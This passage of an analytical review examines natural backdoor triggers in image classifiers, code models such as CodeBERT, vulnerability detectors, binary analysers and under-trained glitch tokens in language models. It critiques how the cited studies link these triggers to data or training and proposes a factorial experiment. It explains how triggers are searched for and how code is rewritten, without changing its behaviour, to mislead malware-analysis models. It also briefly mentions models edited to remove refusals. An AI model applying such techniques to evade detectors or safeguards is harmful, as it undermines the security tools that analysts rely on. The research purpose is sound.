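- The number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay made little difference.

The baseline for these comparisons was the downloaded model, not a copy retrained with the original settings. The team had also optimised the triggers on that model, together with two others, which gave the triggers an advantage on it. Part of the 20-point drop might therefore come from retraining itself rather than the smaller batch size. Retraining probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models retrained with a different learning rate or number of passes showed no such drop, while those retrained with either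 of the smaller batch sizes did.

Reducing the batch size increases the number of weight updates per pass and makes each update noisier, because it averages over fewer pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one pass takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and 782 with batches of 64. Changing the number of passes also changes the number of updates, but it had little effect, so noise seems the more likely explanation for the effect of batch size.

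They conclude that normal training cannot expel the features that triggers exploit. But they also tested a less ordinary procedure, called hardening, which had a much larger effect. Hardening retrains the model on pictures that carry triggers, and it keeps generating new triggers as the model changes. These were the success rates before and after:

| Form of trigger | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with style triggers |
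|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Patch that varies with the picture | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Transferred style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

Accuracy fell by only one to two points. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports scores for triggers that the team's search tools generated, so the low scores seem to mean that the search could no longer find strong triggers, not just that the old ones had stopped working. The photographs were the same throughout, so CIFAR-10 does not make these triggers inevitable. However, hardening also trains the model on new, altered inputs, so one could equally call it a change to the data.

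Ordinary adversarial training, which uses small alterations computed separately for each picture, had a less consistent effect. The team searched for triggers in five models adversarially trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Style triggers had an ASR of 20% on one model, but 60% on another trained against stronger alterations. With only one model at each strength, this increase may be due to chance.

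### Seven settings for CodeBERT

Chen and colleagues adapted the procedure experiment to code. They normally fine-tuned CodeBERT on defect detection with batches of 32 functions, inputs cut off at 400 tokens, five passes through the training data, a learning rate of 0.00002, no weight decay, the AdamW optimiser and a learning-rate schedule with a warm-up. They changed these seven settings one at a time, fine-tuned the pre-trained CodeBERT again after each change, and tested the triggers from their main search on each new model. The attack success rate stayed at around 40%. They conclude that the training procedure has "minimal impact" on natural backdoors.

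They did not search the new models for new triggers, which limits what the result can mean. Write t₀ for an old trigger and ASR(t, m) for the success rate of trigger t on model m. Then for any retrained model m′,

max over t of ASR(t, m′) ≥ ASR(t₀, m′)

The best trigger for the new model works at least as well on that model as the old trigger does. So if an old trigger still works 40% of the time, the new settings did not remove the weakness. They may still have changed it, since a new search might find a trigger that works 70% of the time, and the 40% figure does not show how many other triggers disappeared. The same problem affects the batch-size result for images, where the old triggers lost 20 points but a new search might have found others as strong as before.

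The 40% figure may also hide changes in the individual triggers. CodeBERT's original figure of 37.7% is the average of one trigger at 18.1% and another, for the opposite label, at 57.2%. If the later figures are averages too, a setting that made the detector more likely to predict "defective" could strengthen one trigger and weaken the other with little change in the average.

Every run also started from the same pre-trained weights. Five passes over 21,854 functions in batches of 32 amount to about 3,400 updates at a low learning rate, which is brief compared with pre-training. If the weakness comes from pre-training, changing the fine-tuning settings would hardly affect it. That origin is plausible for the trigger `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, because three of its five tokens are rare or absent in the fine-tuning data. It might also explain why settings mattered more for the ResNet-18,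 which Tao and colleagues trained from scratch. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that ordinary changes to fine-tuning do not remove these triggers from CodeBERT.

The evidence gives even less support to the claim that data matter more than procedure, because Chen and colleagues never compared the two on equal terms. They tested the data hypothesis on code search and summarisation, by computing z-scores and removing tokens from triggers, and the procedure hypothesis on defect detection, by retraining. They implicated the data if a token was associated with a label, but would implicate the procedure only if changing it altered the success rate of a finished trigger. They did not retrain a code-search model with other settings, or retrain a defect detector after removing a dataset bias to see whether its triggers weakened.

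### The same data, different models

Comparing the three defect detectors comes closer to a test that holds the fine-tuning data fixed. Their average ASRs differ tenfold, and the gap appears for both target labels. For the easier label, the triggers reached an ASR of 10% in CodeT5, 57% in CodeBERT and 74% in UniXcoder. For the harder label, they reached 3%, 18% and 62%. The difference between pre-trained models was thus far larger than any that the seven settings produced in CodeBERT.

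A pre-trained model combines an architecture, a body of pre-training data and a pre-training objective, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters. For example, CodeT5's pre-training includes recognising and restoring identifiers. That might make the model harder to mislead with an odd variable name, but so might its different architecture.

In code search, by contrast, the same three models had almost identical ANRs, as one would expect if the triggers exploited something in the shared data, such as the link between `filename` and "file". Chen and colleagues' two hypotheses may therefore each be partly right, but for different tasks, in which case neither would explain all natural backdoors in code models. The data could explain most of the effect in code search, while the effect in defect detection may depend mainly on the pre-trained model.

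### Defences as retraining tests

Chen and colleagues also tested whether defences against planted backdoors would remove natural ones. Three of these defences change the training data or the objective, so retraining with them can also test the effect of the data or the procedure.

Activation clustering sorts the training examples into two groups by the model's internal representations, and removes the smaller group if it is small enough to look suspicious. KillBadCode looks for tokens that make code less predictable and removes the examples that contain them. DeCE keeps all the data but changes the loss, to limit how strongly training pulls the weights towards a trigger. Nobody had tampered with the data here, so the two filters could only remove ordinary functions. These are the average ASRs for defect detection, again with the old triggers:

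| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |

At face value, both the data and the training procedure matter. Filtering the data by clustering removed more than half the effect in UniXcoder, and changing the loss made CodeBERT's triggers about nine points stronger. The loss was not among the seven settings in the retraining experiment, so DeCE's result doesn't contradict that experiment's figures, but it does not fit easily with the general claim that the procedure has minimal impact.

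However, clustering weakened the triggers in two models and almost doubled their success in CodeT5. Chen and colleagues do not report how many functions each filter removed. If a filter removed none, the "defended" model would just be the result of a second training run on the same data. If it removed many, the right comparison would be a model trained after removing the same number at random. UniXcoder's accuracy also fell from 65.6% to 61.7% with clustering, so the filter affected more than the model's response to the triggers.

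The code-search results suggest that retraining itself weakens the old triggers. All three defences weakened them in all three models, raising the ANR by between 2.7 and 8.9 points, whether the defence changed the data or the loss. Some weakening would be expected even if neither change mattered, because the search picked each trigger for working unusually well on one trained model, and some of that success will depend on accidental details of the model that another run does not reproduce. Separating the effect of retraining from that of the defence would require a control model retrained without any defence.

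### Why single runs are not enough

The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of any newly added layer. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance from run to run.

Variation between seeds matters a good deal for the smaller differences. Suppose, for illustration, that the ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, so DeCE's nine-point rise in CodeBERT would be within the normal variation between runs. A larger test set would not help, because it would measure each model more precisely without reducing the variation between models. With 2,732 test functions, the sampling error of an ASR near 40% is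 already only about one point.

The seven-setting experiment is a rough substitute for repeated runs. If the ASR stayed near 40% for CodeBERT in every setting, differences between seeds can't be very large for that model and those triggers. The fall to 23.6% with activation clustering then looks like a real effect, while the rise to 47.1% with DeCE is harder to judge. There is no similar check for CodeT5 or UniXcoder. The 39-point fall in UniXcoder is probably too large to be chance, but that depends on a guess about how much UniXcoder varies from run to run.

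### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and trains a model under every combination of them. For defect detection, it could combine:

- two versions of the fine-tuning data, the original and one in which a program has replaced every identifier with a name drawn at random, regardless of the label
- three pre-trained models: CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder
- two sets of training settings, the usual one and one that differs clearly, for instance with smaller batches and DeCE's loss
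- five random seeds for each combination

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 60 trained models. The renaming breaks every link between a name and a label, but it may remove useful information, so the experimenters would also have to record accuracy.

On each model, they would measure the old triggers, the best triggers from a fresh search, and random names of the same length. The fresh search has to run several times per model, because a lucky search could otherwise pass for a vulnerable model. The results would then fit an equation of the form

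y = μ + D + M + S + DM + DS + MS + DMS + ε

where y is the strength of the best trigger, μ is the overall average, and D, M and S are the effects of data, pre-trained model and settings. The products stand for interactions. A large DS, for example, would mean that the effect of the data depends on the settings, as with the invented `scratch` trigger that needed both skewed data and short training. The remainder ε is the variation between seeds, against which to judge everything else. It would be better to compute y as the log-odds of the ASR, log(ASR / (1 − ASR)), than as the ASR itself, because a trigger at 6% cannot lose 14 points.

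Such a design uses every model in every comparison. The effect of the data would be estimated by comparing 30 models with 30 others, so with the same assumed 8-point variation between seeds, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points instead of 11. The added computing time is moderate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a search on CodeBERT's defect detector took about 15.5 minutes per target label. At that speed, three searches for each of two labels on 60 models would take about 93 hours, in addition to the fine-tuning.

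If triggers became much weaker after the renaming in all three models, biased names in the fine-tuning data would be a cause. If they stayed strong, pre-training or the architectures would be more likely causes. Separating those two would require pre-training the same architecture on different bodies of code, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning. A cruder check that needs less compute would be to train each architecture on defect detection from random starting weights, although a detector that learned from only 21,854 functions might be too inaccurate for its triggers to be informative.

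## Vulnerability detectors and binary analysers that learn project and compiler habits

The defect detectors Chen and colleagues tested had learned from the Devign dataset. Other researchers have changed Devign, or the way detectors learn from it, and retrained the detectors. Their results give more direct evidence about causes than searching for triggers does.

### How Devign labels functions

The Devign dataset consists of C functions from two open-source projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) describes how its creators labelled these functions. They used a list of keywords to pick out commits (recorded changes to the code) that looked related to security. Four security researchers then spent 600 working hours sorting these commits into those that fixed a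 vulnerability and those that did not. A function counts as vulnerable if a vulnerability fix changed it, and as sound if one of the other commits did. The dataset contains each function as it was before the commit.

Each function therefore gets its label from the commit that changed it, and a fix may also change functions that had nothing wrong with them. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which presents a newer dataset called PrimeVul, reports that its two labelling methods were correct for 86% and 92% of functions, in samples of 50 each. Some of the errors came from vulnerabilities spread across several functions, and others from commits that had nothing to do with security.

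Labels made this way can easily correlate with a project's coding habits. If one part of QEMU received many security fixes, the variable names and library calls common in that part will appear more often in the functions labelled vulnerable. Because the dataset covers only two projects, training does little to favour patterns that would hold in a third.

Near-copies are another problem. The usual split puts about 80% of the functions in the training set. If the split is random and a test function has one near-copy in the dataset, the model has usually seen that copy in training and can remember its label. Risse and Böhme removed all duplicates from the other dataset they used, VulDeePecker, and replaced words that revealed the label, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function. They did both before any training, so their results don't show how much the duplicates would have helped.

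### What word counts can predict

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that the vulnerability detection task is badly posed. Of 81 papers on the subject from leading venues, 88% define it as deciding whether a single function, shown on its own, contains a security flaw. Risse and colleagues found that for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, deciding this requires seeing more of the program. One of their example functions divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if a caller passes zero, but nothing in the function shows whether any caller does.

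They then trained a simple classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. It performed comparably to the best detectors. Word counts discard the order of the code, so this classifier could not have detected whether a program checks a pointer before or after using it.

This shows that the labels are predictable from vocabulary, but not that CodeBERT predicts them in the same way. Some of the words may also be fair evidence, as `strcpy` is. Risse and colleagues conclude that detectors do rely on spurious features. Their finding about missing context supports this, because if a function doesn't contain the information needed to judge it, a detector can only do better than guessing by using features that merely correlate with the label, and no choice of optimiser or learning rate could fix that.

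### Names and calls typical of the other class

In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) tested which surface features detectors use. One FFmpeg function in their study leaks memory, and CodeBERT gave it a 95% probability of being vulnerable. When they renamed its variables from `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 23%, although the leak was still there.

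For each class, they listed the variable names that occur only in that class in the training data, in order of frequency. They then renamed the variables in every test function, choosing at random from the top of the opposite class's list. In a second experiment, they inserted library calls typical of the opposite class, five at each of five places. They put the calls behind a condition that is never true, so they never ran.

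They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags). Besides Devign, they used Big-Vul, a set of 188,636 functions, about 6% of them vulnerable.

| Change to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | UniXcoder, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
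| Random names | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Opposite class's five commonest names | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Opposite class's calls | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The rows for random changes provide a comparison that Chen and colleagues' work on defect detectors lacks. Rahman and colleagues also chose their variable names by counting, without searching the model for weaknesses. Pre-training can hardly have taught CodeBERT which variable names go with vulnerable functions in FFmpeg, because it involves no vulnerability labels. The effect therefore most likely comes from the fine-tuning data. For the defect detectors, this supports the data hypothesis better than the inverted triggers do.

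An F1 score doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly false alarms or missed vulnerabilities. A detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of vulnerable functions. In the common version of Devign, p is 45.6%, which gives an F1 of 0.63, no worse than the real detectors before any change. But UniXcoder's fall to 0.34 can't come from false alarms alone, because at that share an F1 of 0.34 means it missed at least 55% of the vulnerable functions, however many false alarms it raised. Calls typical of non-vulnerable functions evidently caused the detector to miss a lot of vulnerable code.

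### Training a detector to ignore names

Rahman and colleagues considered giving the training functions random names and retraining the detector to see whether the effect disappears, but decided that this would take too long with large pre-trained models. They instead added a second stage of training, which they call CausalVul.

In this stage a small network receives two descriptions at once. One, r, is the detector's final representation of the function x that it has to classify. The other, m, is an early-layer representation of a different function that has the same label and shares typical names or calls with x. The network can learn to take the cue of the names from m. To classify a new function, CausalVul combines its r with the m of 40 functions drawn at random from the training set and averages the answers:

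P(y | do(x)) ≈ (1/40) Σᵢ P(y | r, mᵢ)

Here do(x) means setting the code to x by intervention, independently of whatever made certain names and labels occur together. Since the 40 functions have varied names, the names' influence should roughly cancel out.

The best of six variants improved F1 on unaltered test functions by 2 to 5 points, averaged over three runs with different seeds. Results on the altered functions were uneven. With the opposite class's calls inserted, UniXcoder's F1 on Devign rose from 0.35 to 0.57. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, rose from 0.47 to 0.52 with one variant but fell to 0.35 and 0.39 with two others. On Big-Vul, no variant reached an F1 above 0.14 with these calls inserted.

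Rahman and colleagues kept the original labelled functions and changed how the detector learned from them, so the gains suggest that the training procedure affects how heavily a detector relies on names. This change is much larger than varying any of the seven settings that Chen and colleagues tested. However, it also partly changes the training data, because the variant behind UniXcoder's 22-point gain trains on functions with typical calls inserted as dead code, the same alteration used in the test.

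Risse and Böhme object that Rahman and colleagues never tested the detectors on changes that the method had not prepared them for. The closest they came was to train detectors on one dataset and test them on the other. Detectors trained on Big-Vul improved on Devign by 7 to 10 points with CodeBERT and 6 to 14 with UniXcoder, but by at most 4 with GraphCodeBERT. Detectors trained on Devign improved on Big-Vul by only 1 or 2 points with CodeBERT and UniXcoder.

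### Does the repair hold for unseen changes?

Risse and Böhme designed their own experiment around this question. They took six detectors and wrote ten changes that leave a function's behaviour alone, such as renaming its parameters, reordering them, or adding comments or code that never runs. An eleventh option applied one of the ten at random. They fine-tuned each detector on the original functions and again on functions altered by each change, then tested it on functions altered by the same change or by a different one. These are the average differences, in percentage points, from the score with no changes at all:

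| Training functions | Test functions | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Altered | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Altered in the same way | Altered | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Altered in a different way | Altered | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same change restored about two thirds of the lost score, but training on a different change restored none of it and seemed to lower the score slightly further. Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors merely overfit to the new surface features.

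The lack of recovery is better supported than the extra loss of 0.7 points on Devign. That loss is small and might mean only that training on altered code makes a detector slightly worse at everything. Testing the retrained detectors on unaltered functions would check this, but the procedure does not include that test.

Training on a mixture of changes worked better. Risse and Böhme left out one change and applied a randomly chosen one of the others to each training function. The detectors then recovered part of their lost performance on the change left out. Some of the changes are similar (several add comments), so part of this recovery may come from training on changes that resemble the one tested. Still, the benefit of retraining seems to extend a little beyond the exact changes used.

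In their tests, random renaming lowered most detectors' scores by about one point or less, similar to what Rahman and colleagues found. Reordering the parameters had a much larger effect, lowering scores by 2.3 to 10.6 points depending on the detector, as did pasting in code from the training set as a comment, which lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

Almost any change to a function also seemed to make CodeBERT more likely to answer "vulnerable". On average, the changes raised the share of sound functions it flagged by 14 percentage points and the share of vulnerable functions by 8. The sizes are doubtful, because the rates reported for unaltered functions imply an accuracy of about 79%, but Risse and Böhme report 65%. If the direction is right, an odd name that makes CodeBERT answer "vulnerable" needs a stricter baseline than one that makes it answer "sound".

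### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A detector that recognises vulnerabilities should change its prediction when a programmer fixes one. Risse and Böhme's second experiment tested this with VulnPatchPairs, a dataset that pairs each vulnerable function from Devign with its repaired version.

They trained each detector once on Devign and once on the pairs. The vulnerable functions were the same both times, and only the sound ones differed. The average accuracies were:

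| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Risse and Böhme describe the 43.4% as an inability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. That fits three of the six detectors, which scored between 50% and 53%. It doesn't fit CodeBERT, which scored 29.4%. A detector that gives both members of every pair the same answer scores exactly 50%. In general,

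accuracy = ½ + (c − w)/2

where c is the share of pairs with both answers right and w is the share with both wrong. For CodeBERT, w exceeds c by 41 points, so in at least 41% of the pairs it called the vulnerable version sound and the repaired version vulnerable. Something in the repaired versions pushed it towards "vulnerable". It may have been the extra checks that repairs often add. It may also have been a difference in formatting, since Risse and Böhme copied the vulnerable functions from the existing dataset but extracted the repaired ones from the projects themselves.

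Retraining CodeBERT on the pairs raised its accuracy on them from 29.4% to 57.1%. Both versions started from the same pre-trained weights, so the choice of sound examples must account for most of the reversal. This is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that training data can set the direction of a detector's errors.

However, the retrained detectors had not learned to recognise vulnerabilities in general. They scored 55.9% on Devign, which Risse and Böhme point out is better than a coin toss, but always answering "sound" would score about 54%.

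Large language models do not do much better on such pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports net scores between −0.03 and +0.22 for 61 models, and for 37 of them the uncertainty interval includes zero. Some open models flagged nearly every function, and others cleared nearly every one. The study also compared eight models with "abliterated" variants, whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. In seven cases the edit moved the net score by no more than 0.035 but changed the model's default answer. A change made after training can therefore shift a model towards one verdict with little effect on how well it tells the two versions apart. These models may still be able to find vulnerabilities when they can read the whole program.

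### Compiler habits in binary code

Malware analysts often have only the compiled program, a sequence of machine instructions without variable names or types. Neural networks help them work out where functions begin, what arguments they take, what their names might have been, how the compiler optimised them and which functions resemble each other. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) looked for natural triggers in 15 models for these five tasks.

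Such code has lost most traces of programmers' naming habits, but it still reflects the habits of compilers. Under a common convention for 64-bit programs, a function receives its third argument in a register (a storage slot in the processor) whose lower half is `edx`. Any function called later may overwrite this register, so compilers tend to copy the argument to a register that called functions must preserve, for instance with `mov ebx, edx`. This instruction is frequent in functions whose third argument is a 32-bit integer and fairly rare elsewhere. EKLAVYA, a network that predicts argument types, learned this association, and it tends to predict an integer third argument even in other functions that contain the instruction.

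Zhang and colleagues searched for triggers among whole instructions, because an arbitrary sequence of tokens is rarely a legal one. They collected 119,640 instructions, which allow about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations of three, far too many to try. They got round this by starting from a weighted mixture:

t = Σᵢ γᵢ d(i), with every γᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ γᵢ = 1

where d(i) is the list of numbers that represents instruction i inside the model. The weights can change smoothly, so the search can follow the gradient and shift weight towards instructions that mislead the model. The five instructions with the most weight become the candidates.

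The tool rewrites a short block of code so that the trigger performs part of the block's computation, because just inserting an instruction would usually break the program. It runs the block from several random starting states and records what changes. A constraint solver then looks for a new sequence that contains the trigger and produces the same changes. Several runs are necessary because a register that goes from 6 to 12 might have been doubled or set to 12, and a second run in which it goes from 37 to 74 rules out the second possibility. Finally, the tool checks symbolically that the old and new blocks are equivalent.

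In one example, the original code stores a value at the address in register `rdi`. An earlier instruction has set `rsi` to `rdi` + 24, so the tool can write the same address as `rsi` − 24. The program behaves as before, but the model's input changes. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,800 altered programs to check that their behaviour was unchanged. All passed when the tool worked on the compiler's own assembly code, and 93.3% passed when it had only the finished program.

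### When a shortcut is a trigger

With one inserted instruction, the 15 models failed on an average of 64% of the functions they had previously got right. The average rose to 86% with three instructions and 95% with seven. Three instructions altered functions by 11% on average, but by 35% in the tests of StateFormer, another type-prediction model, because its test functions are short.

These rates count any wrong answer, while a trigger has to push the output in one direction. The difference matters a great deal in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared their triggers with Malware Makeover, a method that rewrites each function separately until the model fails. They also tried random instructions. The table shows success rates with seven trigger instructions, or an equally large rewrite:

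| Model | Triggers, any error | Triggers, chosen error | Malware Makeover, any error | Malware Makeover, chosen error | Random instructions, chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKLAVYA | 96.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% | 39.6% | 22.8% |
| in-nomine (function names) | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| StateFormer | 94.9% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Malware Makeover made StateFormer fail on 84% of functions but produced the chosen error on only about 1%. Its most effective step moves part of a function to another place in the file, outside the code these models take as input, so their predictions rely on what is left. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence of a trigger. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues found clearly meet the definition, and the random baseline shows that other instructions would not have had the same effect.

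By this standard, the results for source code are less complete. Rahman and colleagues showed that names and calls typical of one class mislead detectors, but they gave each function its own random selection and report no rate for any single name. To show that `dst0` is a trigger, they would have to insert it into many vulnerable functions and count how many CodeBERT then classifies as not vulnerable. CodeBERT's reversed predictions on patched functions tend to go in one direction, but nobody has identified the feature responsible.

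### Evidence that compilers are the cause

Zhang and colleagues attribute natural triggers to defects in datasets, training processes or both, but they investigated only the data. For each target class they computed how much more common the trigger instructions are in that class than outside it:

R₂ = (k₁/nₐ) / (k₂/(n − nₐ))

Here n is the number of training functions and nₐ is the number in the target class. The trigger occurs in k₁ functions in that class and k₂ functions outside it. If a trigger occurred in 30% of the functions with an integer argument and in 2% of the others, R₂ would be 15. For EKLAVYA, success rates ranged from 56% for the target "float" to 84% for "int". R₂ followed a similar trend, and the size of the target class mattered less.

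This is an association across six target classes, and the search had already selected the instructions because they worked well. It is consistent with the explanation for `mov ebx, edx`, but nobody retrained EKLAVYA to test that explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also found a three-byte trigger using XDA, a model that locates functions, and tested it on DeepDi, a commercial tool with a different architecture. When they placed the bytes just before each function, DeepDi's F1 for finding functions fell from 91.6% to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that both models overfit to the same compiler patterns. Another possible explanation is an ambiguity in the instruction set, which would exist whatever the training data. The last of the three bytes begins a jump instruction that needs one more byte, so a tool that starts decoding there will treat the function's first byte as part of the jump.

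The closest work in this area to a retraining test concerns obfuscated code, meaning code rewritten to make it hard to analyse. Kwon and Koo found that models trained directly on a fairly small set of obfuscated programs did better on such code than models trained on large amounts of ordinary code. Generalising between the two kinds remained difficult, and Risse and Böhme found something similar for source code.

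Compiled code would allow a cleaner experiment than source code. One could recompile the same programs while preventing the compiler from using `ebx`, which would remove `mov ebx, edx` from the training data without changing any argument types, and then retrain EKLAVYA. If the instruction no longer made the model predict "integer", the association in the data was necessary for the trigger. But the compiler would then have to copy the argument to another register, and a new search might well find that the new copying instruction had become a trigger.

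## Rare tokens the model has hardly seen in training

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occur in its training data, so the model never learns what to do with them and can make mistakes when they appear. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they visibly disrupt the output. A name such as `filename` can mislead a model for the opposite reason, because the model has seen it often and learned what usually appears with it.

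### How an unused token gets into the vocabulary

Engineers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. BPE also keeps the parts of each new token, so after it has built `BOOLEAN`, the fragment `OOLEAN` stays in the vocabulary, although it almost never appears on its own.

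BPE counts every occurrence of a string, so a string repeated often enough in a single file can become a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several StarCoder2 tokens to single documents in the published sample used to build its vocabulary. One document, which showed how long a Java variable name can be, repeated a name made of misspelt placeholder Latin beginning `Loremipumdolorsitamet`. Another contained binary data written out as letters and digits, which produced tokens such as `BjKPZFq`.

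A string that was frequent in the tokeniser's sample may almost disappear from the model's training data if engineers then filter or deduplicate that data. For example, *Error starting Forge*, a 2013 post on a Minecraft forum, includes a log whose lines are labelled `[ForgeModLoader]`. A few long logs like this would be enough to make `ForgeModLoader` a token, and a filter that removes logs or repeated lines would then leave the model with few examples of it. The string is a token in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) list it among those that these models handle strangely. They suspect that the tokeniser's data included game logs and online shops' internal data that were left out of the more carefully selected training data.

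Readers of the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* found a similar explanation for its most famous token, `SolidGoldMagikarp`. The token is the username of a prolific member of a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. One reader suggested that a later filter removed such comments because they contained no real text. This is plausible, but it is still a guess about OpenAI's data.

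Rare tokens can arise even when no data is filtered out. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) built a vocabulary from a random 0.25% of its training data, 36,052 files out of 14.4 million. Suppose a name occurs 400 times in one of those files and nowhere else. BPE gives it the same priority as a word that occurs once in every 90 files, because both occur about 400 times in the sample. In the full dataset, the word occurs about 160,000 times, but the name still occurs only 400 times. The paper's ordinary BPE vocabulary contained such names, including `PHPFHIR` from a single PHP project and `chordie` from a repository called guitartools.

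### What happens to the token's vector

A model uses a vector (a row of numbers) for each token in two places. The input vector represents the token when it appears in the text, and the model uses the output vector to score it as a possible next token. Some models have separate input and output vectors, while others use the same vector for both, which researchers call tied embeddings.

With separate vectors, the loss at each training step depends only on the input vectors of tokens in that batch. An absent token's input vector therefore gets no gradient, and only weight decay can change it. With decoupled weight decay, the kind in the AdamW optimiser, each step multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After N steps without a gradient, the starting vector w₀ has become

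w_N = (1 − ηλ)ᴺ w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλN) w₀

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, ηλN is 3, and the vector shrinks to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its original size. Other ordinary settings shrink it much less. Chizhov and colleagues trained small models for 60,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that rose to 0.0003 and then fell almost to zero. Those settings would shrink an unused vector by only about 9%.

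Developers also differ in where they apply the decay. Land and Bartolo report that the first version of OLMo, an open language model, did not apply weight decay to these vectors. Version 1.7 did, and its unused input vectors ended up close to zero. GPT-NeoX applies decay only to weights that take part in the current step, so its unused vectors stayed small but clearly above zero. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, though, and many networks rescale vectors before using them. A vector at 5% of its original size may therefore still act as a random signal.

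Output vectors do get a gradient for unused tokens, because the model scores its whole vocabulary at every step. For token j, the gradient of the usual loss is

∂L/∂uⱼ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) h

where uⱼ is the output vector, h is the model's internal state, pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j, and yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an unused token yⱼ is always 0, so training keeps pushing uⱼ away from h. All unused tokens get similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction, which makes the model very unlikely to output them.

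In a model with tied embeddings, the updates that make an unseen token less likely as output also change its input vector. When the token appears in a prompt, the model then represents it with a vector that training has adjusted only to make the token improbable. Chizhov and colleagues, whose models have tied embeddings, write that the vectors of tokens absent from training do not change. Land and Bartolo's account, in which these vectors do change, is more likely to be right for such models.

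### The first reports

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens while grouping GPT vectors by similarity. The same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of unrelated groups, so they asked models to repeat them. ChatGPT repeated `SolidGoldMagikarp` as "distribute" and `TheNitromeFan` as "182". An older GPT-3 model replied that it had not heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. It sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting that should always pick the most probable next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several answers were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave.

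They tried all 50,257 tokens on the GPT-3 model and passed the suspicious ones to ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374 of them. They classed 241 of these as merely confused, mostly fragments such as `ignty`, which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 caused the stranger behaviour.

Land and Bartolo turned this into a systematic search in two stages. In the first, they rank tokens using the model's weights alone. For models with separate vectors, they look for the shortest input vectors. For tied ones, they average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result r, and compute the cosine distance of every token's vector u from it:

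C(u, r) = 1 − (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

A small distance means u points in nearly the same direction as the unused vectors. The second stage tests the 2% of tokens that look least trained by giving the model repetitive prompts in which it should output the token. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all of these prompts.

OLMo's training data are public, so the ranking could be compared with the number of times each token occurred in training. The ranking closely followed these counts, and the top-ranked 2% of tokens contained about nine in ten of those that would have failed the prompt check. Across the models tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. In the largest StarCoder2 model, 128 of the 968 tokens tested were confirmed.

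### Code models and newer language models

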